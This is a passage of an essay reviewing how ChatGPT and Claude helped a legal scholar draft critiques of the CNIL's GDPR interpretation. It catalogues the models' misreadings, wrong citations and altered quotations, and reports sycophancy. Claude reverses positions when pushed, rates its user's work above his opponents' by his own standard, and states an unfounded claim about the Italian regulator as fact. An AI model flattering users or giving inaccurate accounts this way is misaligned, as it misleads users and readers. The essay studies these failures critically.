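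The claim that the CNIL's reading changes "only the paperwork" is also too strong. Without the statistical presumption, a company that reuses its data for an unannounced purpose must normally pass the CNIL's compatibility test. Some projects could fail this test, which depends on what people could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, what the consequences may be and what safeguards exist. The critique also treats other legal grounds as an alternative to the presumption, but the CNIL requires a legal ground even for compatible reuse. A company that relies on its legitimate interests must meet the three conditions in the CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, which include weighing those interests against people's rights. These checks do not stop someone from later misusing a lawfully trained model, so Takagi's case for controlling decisions still holds.

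*AI・機械学習と個人の権利* (Kurita 2025) gives Takagi some independent support on that point. Masahiro Kurita, a law professor at Nagoya University, writes that harms such as discriminatory scoring arise mainly when people use a system, and that preventing them does not necessarily require individual consent to training. But Kurita also considers the right to give or refuse consent important to personal autonomy, whereas Takagi values consent only as a means to good decisions.

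## What the models got wrong and who caught it

Takagi published many of the models' mistakes with his corrections, so readers can often see who noticed an error and what happened to it. He cut most of ChatGPT's replies and several of Claude's drafts, so the models probably made other mistakes that he didn't publish.

### Misread sources

The most dangerous misreading was one that someone who did not already know the Council of Europe's 1997 texts would have had no reason to question. While tracing the history of Recital 162 for the critique of the CNIL, ChatGPT wrote that the Council of Europe had said the same thing as the recital. Takagi's argument depends on the recital having departed from the 1997 texts. ChatGPT had read his blog post on this point and praised its clarity a few exchanges earlier. When he told it to look at the post again, it thanked him for stopping it and withdrew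 the claim.

Later, ChatGPT cited a Council of Europe explanation from the early 2000s that defined statistical purposes in nearly the same words as the recital. Takagi found that the link led to Recommendation (97) 18, the document already under discussion. ChatGPT then called its description misleading. If Takagi had not recognised the document, he might have counted the same source twice.

ChatGPT also described the submission from PERIFEM, the French retail trade association, as a civil society proposal connected with the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, and listed it as support for the CNIL's strict definition. Takagi had not noticed the error, but he thought the document looked important and asked what PERIFEM was. ChatGPT then found that PERIFEM represented businesses that wanted looser rules, so the first description was wrong about both the submission's author and its aim.

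Claude wrongly told Takagi that the CNIL had invented a requirement that statistical results be anonymous, citing Recital 162, which says only that they are not personal data. Under the GDPR, information that does not relate to an identifiable person is anonymous, so the CNIL had added nothing. Nobody openly corrected the mistake, but the point does not appear in the finished critique.

### Wrong references

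While outlining the same critique, Claude placed the relevance principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which is about accuracy. Takagi corrected this to 5(1)(c), the provision his whole theory is based on, and referred Claude back to his earlier post on it. In another prompt, Takagi miscited the GDPR's article on statistics as Article 83. Claude used the correct number, 89, without mentioning the error.

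In the critique of Solove and Hartzog, Takagi left Claude's text unchanged and put his corrections in footnotes. Claude lists three elements of David Lyon's definition of surveillance and then calls the fourth decisive. Takagi asks in a footnote whether "fourth" should be "third". Claude put "systematic" and "routine" on one line, and if they count separately, the purpose of the surveillance is the fourth element.

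Claude's opening criticism was that the authors confuse crawling, the bulk copying of pages, with scraping, the extraction of particular data. It credited the distinction to Takagi's opinion of June 2024. In another, more important footnote, Takagi notes that he had not contrasted the two words, though he had made the point in substance. Claude was therefore faulting the authors for missing a distinction that it had worded itself. Claude's English summary leaves the criticism out.

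That summary ends by citing Takagi's own articles, but it translates the title and journal name instead of using the official English ones, and it omits the latest volume. He gives the correct details in a footnote. In the CNIL critique, Claude also got the title of his earlier English post wrong.

### Quotations that changed

Takagi turned to the quotations late, after ChatGPT had reviewed the argument twice. When he asked whether the French version quoted French originals, Claude replied that it had probably made its own translation of the Council of Europe's memorandum from the English. Takagi then supplied the official wording of Recital 29 of the 1995 directive, first in French and then in English, and Claude found that it had misquoted it in both languages. Takagi went through the English version himself and found that two quotations from the CNIL were translations from the French,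 although the CNIL publishes an English text. He also found that the opening of paragraph 13 of the memorandum did not match the original.

The most important passage is paragraph 13 of the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum Recommendation No.R (97) 18* (1997), which opens by saying that help with planning and decision-making is relevant to officials who make both general and individual decisions. It then says that personal data collected for statistics may be used only for general decisions. Claude misquoted the memorandum even though Takagi had pasted the English text into the conversation before Claude wrote its draft.

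The block quotation in the English version now matches the official text. But the French and Japanese versions still begin the paragraph with a different sentence, probably a translation of the one Takagi had rejected. It says that the results of statistical processing can be used for both types of decision, a claim that is not in the original. The change helps Takagi, because he and the CNIL disagree about this use of results. The altered paragraph now includes the distinction he argues for, that results may be used for both types of decision but personal data for only one. The French text labels the passage "notre traduction" (our translation), and the French officials he hoped to persuade are likely to read that version.

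A trace of the old wording also remains in English. Near the end, the critique puts quotation marks around a list of general decisions that includes "rating scales, prevention campaigns, traffic plans". These are not the words of the official list, which has "scales of assessment, vaccination campaigns, organisation of transport", though the meaning is close.

All three versions also report that the memorandum calls the statistical purpose an "intermediate purpose". The memorandum actually calls it "an immediate purpose, underpinning intermediate purposes", but the critique replaces the sentence that would have shown this with an ellipsis. The error matters little, because the statistics lead to other uses either way.

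The January summary has a similar problem that Takagi does not flag. It quotes a sentence from paragraph 29 of the memorandum, on the danger of data being "diverted to non-statistical uses", but the wording is not the Council of Europe's. The February critique quotes the same sentence in different words, ending in "diverted to non-statistical purposes". In January Claude was working from Takagi's Japanese papers, so it probably translated his translation back into English.

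Neither Takagi nor the models used the memorandum's most helpful sentence, "Statistical knowledge is not an end in itself." It appears in paragraph 11, just before the two paragraphs discussed above, and answers the CNIL's phrase "for themselves". According to paragraph 2, statistics also lead to "collective judgments or decisions", which the CNIL's definition excludes.

Some of the other passages they left out are less convenient for Takagi. Paragraph 3 warns that statistical results can sometimes reveal whose data went into them. The sentence after the quoted part of paragraph 13 says that organisations often separate the staff who handle statistics from those who take individual decisions. That safeguard would be awkward for a bank that trains a model on its own customers' data and then scores those customers.

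### Agreement with Takagi

In its advice to the Paris transport operator, the CNIL gave three examples of processing that is not purely statistical: raising an alert when a crowd becomes too dense, showing an advertisement as someone passes a screen, and closing a place when it is full. Claude first called all three sound, because the system acts at once on the people it has just measured. Takagi accepted the advertising example but doubted the others. He asked which personal data about the people outside a station the decision is based on if the station closes its doors at a certain number.

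Claude called this very sharp and reversed its position, though it had found the opposite view equally clear one reply earlier. It said that closing the doors was merely managing capacity, since the people turned away had not even been counted, and that the examples were strong evidence that the CNIL did not understand what a decision is. The new answer is better under Takagi's theory, because a decision about individuals has to sort them by their data.

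The published critique, including its French and Japanese versions, still calls the three examples "well-chosen" for the reason Claude had abandoned. Takagi had said it might be better not to mention the examples at all, but he approved the draft. The printed record doesn't show that anyone noticed the contradiction.

ChatGPT could be just as accommodating. When Takagi suggested that PERIFEM was not talking about decisions at all when it spoke of groups, ChatGPT called this mostly right. But in its previous reply, it had said that PERIFEM wanted to use visitor counts to stay within limits on the number of visitors, which means deciding how many people may enter.

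In the January conversation, Takagi's questions invited harsh answers. He asked for Claude's frank opinion of how Solove and Hartzog argue, and then whether legal scholars are comfortable with this sort of thing. Claude replied that law rewards people for raising problems, while engineers have to solve them. It predicted that the article would contribute almost nothing to the practical design of the law.

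The model also drew up a table comparing the authors with Takagi, its user. It described their definitions as rough, their treatment of the law's purpose as shallow and their style as rhetorical, and his as precise, deep and analytical. It criticised the authors for neglecting the OECD negotiations and German data protection law, both special subjects of Takagi's. Individual criticisms may still be right, but the comparison cannot show whose theory is better because it used Takagi's own opinions as the standard.

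The worst case concerns the Italian data protection authority. In the video, Solove says it accused OpenAI of violating the GDPR and was then "made to walk that back". Claude took this as a hint of political pressure. Takagi said this was starting to sound like a conspiracy theory, and later added that some people in Europe must understand that regulators should not object to AI training. Claude then suggested that the Italians might have returned to the law's original purpose. In its English summary, Claude introduced this as "another interpretation" and stated it as fact a paragraph later. The authority had in fact fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis.

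Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. Two transcripts are not enough to measure it, because Takagi was often right and a model should agree with a correct objection. But there is evidence that a user can steer a model's legal judgements. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on how to supply terms missing from contracts, quotes a finding by Waldon and colleagues that models' judgements about language "can be easily 'gamified' to reflect a user's preconceived biases". Waldon and colleagues changed the judgements by slightly varying the prompt, whereas Takagi gave Claude three documents setting out his position and then asked leading questions.

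### What the second model's review caught

Takagi asked ChatGPT whether any of the logic in Claude's draft was unnatural, and ChatGPT's two reviews sharpened the argument in several places. In the exchanges he printed, however, neither review corrects a misquotation or the passage on the CNIL's examples.

After both reviews, Takagi found another error of substance. The draft said that the 1997 rule forbids using statistical results to make individual decisions about the people who supplied the data. He pointed out that the rule protects those people from such decisions whether or not anyone uses the results, and Claude removed the reference to results. Read alone, the new sentence is too broad, because it would stop a bank from ever making a decision about a customer whose data had gone into its statistics. A few lines later, the critique limits the ban to decisions based on the person's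 contribution.

A Thai experiment gives another reason not to rely on agreement between two models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 bar exam answers. They agreed closely where the grading rules covered the case. Where the rules did not settle a point of interpretation, the examiners split two to one between two reasonable readings, but 22 of the 26 models gave grades that matched or came close to the majority reading. A second model may therefore repeat the first one's choice on questions where lawyers differ. Grading exam answers is a much narrower task than reviewing a critique, and the majority was only two examiners. In Takagi's case, his preferred answer was also visible to both models.

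### Other research on models and legal texts

Claude's misquotations resemble errors found in a Japanese test of models' legal knowledge. *大規模言語モデルを用いた End-to-Endの法令あてはめとその出力を利用した検索拡張手法の検証* (Sakakibara, Li and Yoshioka, 2026) tested two openly available models on statements about the Civil Code from the 2023 and 2024 bar exams. The models had to mark each statement correct or incorrect and quote the provision that settled it. Many of the quoted provisions were wrong, and the models often reasoned from the wrong text.

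The researchers then used a simple word-matching search to find provisions and told the models to rely only on those. The table shows the share of correct answers. Because every question had two possible answers, guessing would get about half right.

| Model and exam | No provisions supplied | 5 provisions supplied | 15 provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 2023 (109 questions) | 62% | 81% | 87% |
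| gpt-oss-120b, 2024 (73 questions) | 59% | 71% | 81% |
| Llama 4, 2023 (109 questions) | 66% | 81% | 80% |
| Llama 4, 2024 (73 questions) | 53% | 79% | 74% |

Retrieval helped both gpt-oss and Llama 4 a great deal, but extra provisions helped only gpt-oss. Llama 4 did slightly worse with them, perhaps because more of the text was irrelevant. Even when the search had found every provision needed, the models got 5% to 25% of the questions wrong.

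Sakakibara and colleagues also tried using the models' inaccurate versions of provisions as search terms, since these often shared words with the real ones. On the 2024 questions, this raised gpt-oss's score from 71% to as much as 84% but did not improve Llama 4's best score.

These results support Takagi's practice of supplying documents, but they do not measure how faithfully a model copies a supplied document, which is where Claude failed with paragraph 13. Takagi's questions also had no answer key, and he wanted an argument rather than a yes or no.

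Research on interpretation is closer to what Takagi asked ChatGPT to do with the CNIL's French. Some American judges have asked chatbots what ordinary words mean. Judge Kevin Newsom, for example, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested a range of newer models on questions that ordinary people had already answered, and found the models' legal interpretations unstable. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Grimmelmann (2025), announcing an earlier draft, called the results of experiments with such uses "brittle and arbitrary".

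*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection, that asking even a more reliable model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. Takagi partly avoided this problem by asking ChatGPT whether the CNIL's sentence could also have the Council of Europe's meaning.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Generative Gap Filling* finds that the surrounding text of a contract is enough to recover the term the parties would have written, an answer that can be checked. Takagi's dispute with the CNIL cannot be checked in this way, because nobody has established what the drafters of Recital 162 meant by adding "this result".

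Newer models have since replaced the ones Takagi used for the two critiques. The models in the Japanese test date from 2025 and were weaker than the best available even then, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform.
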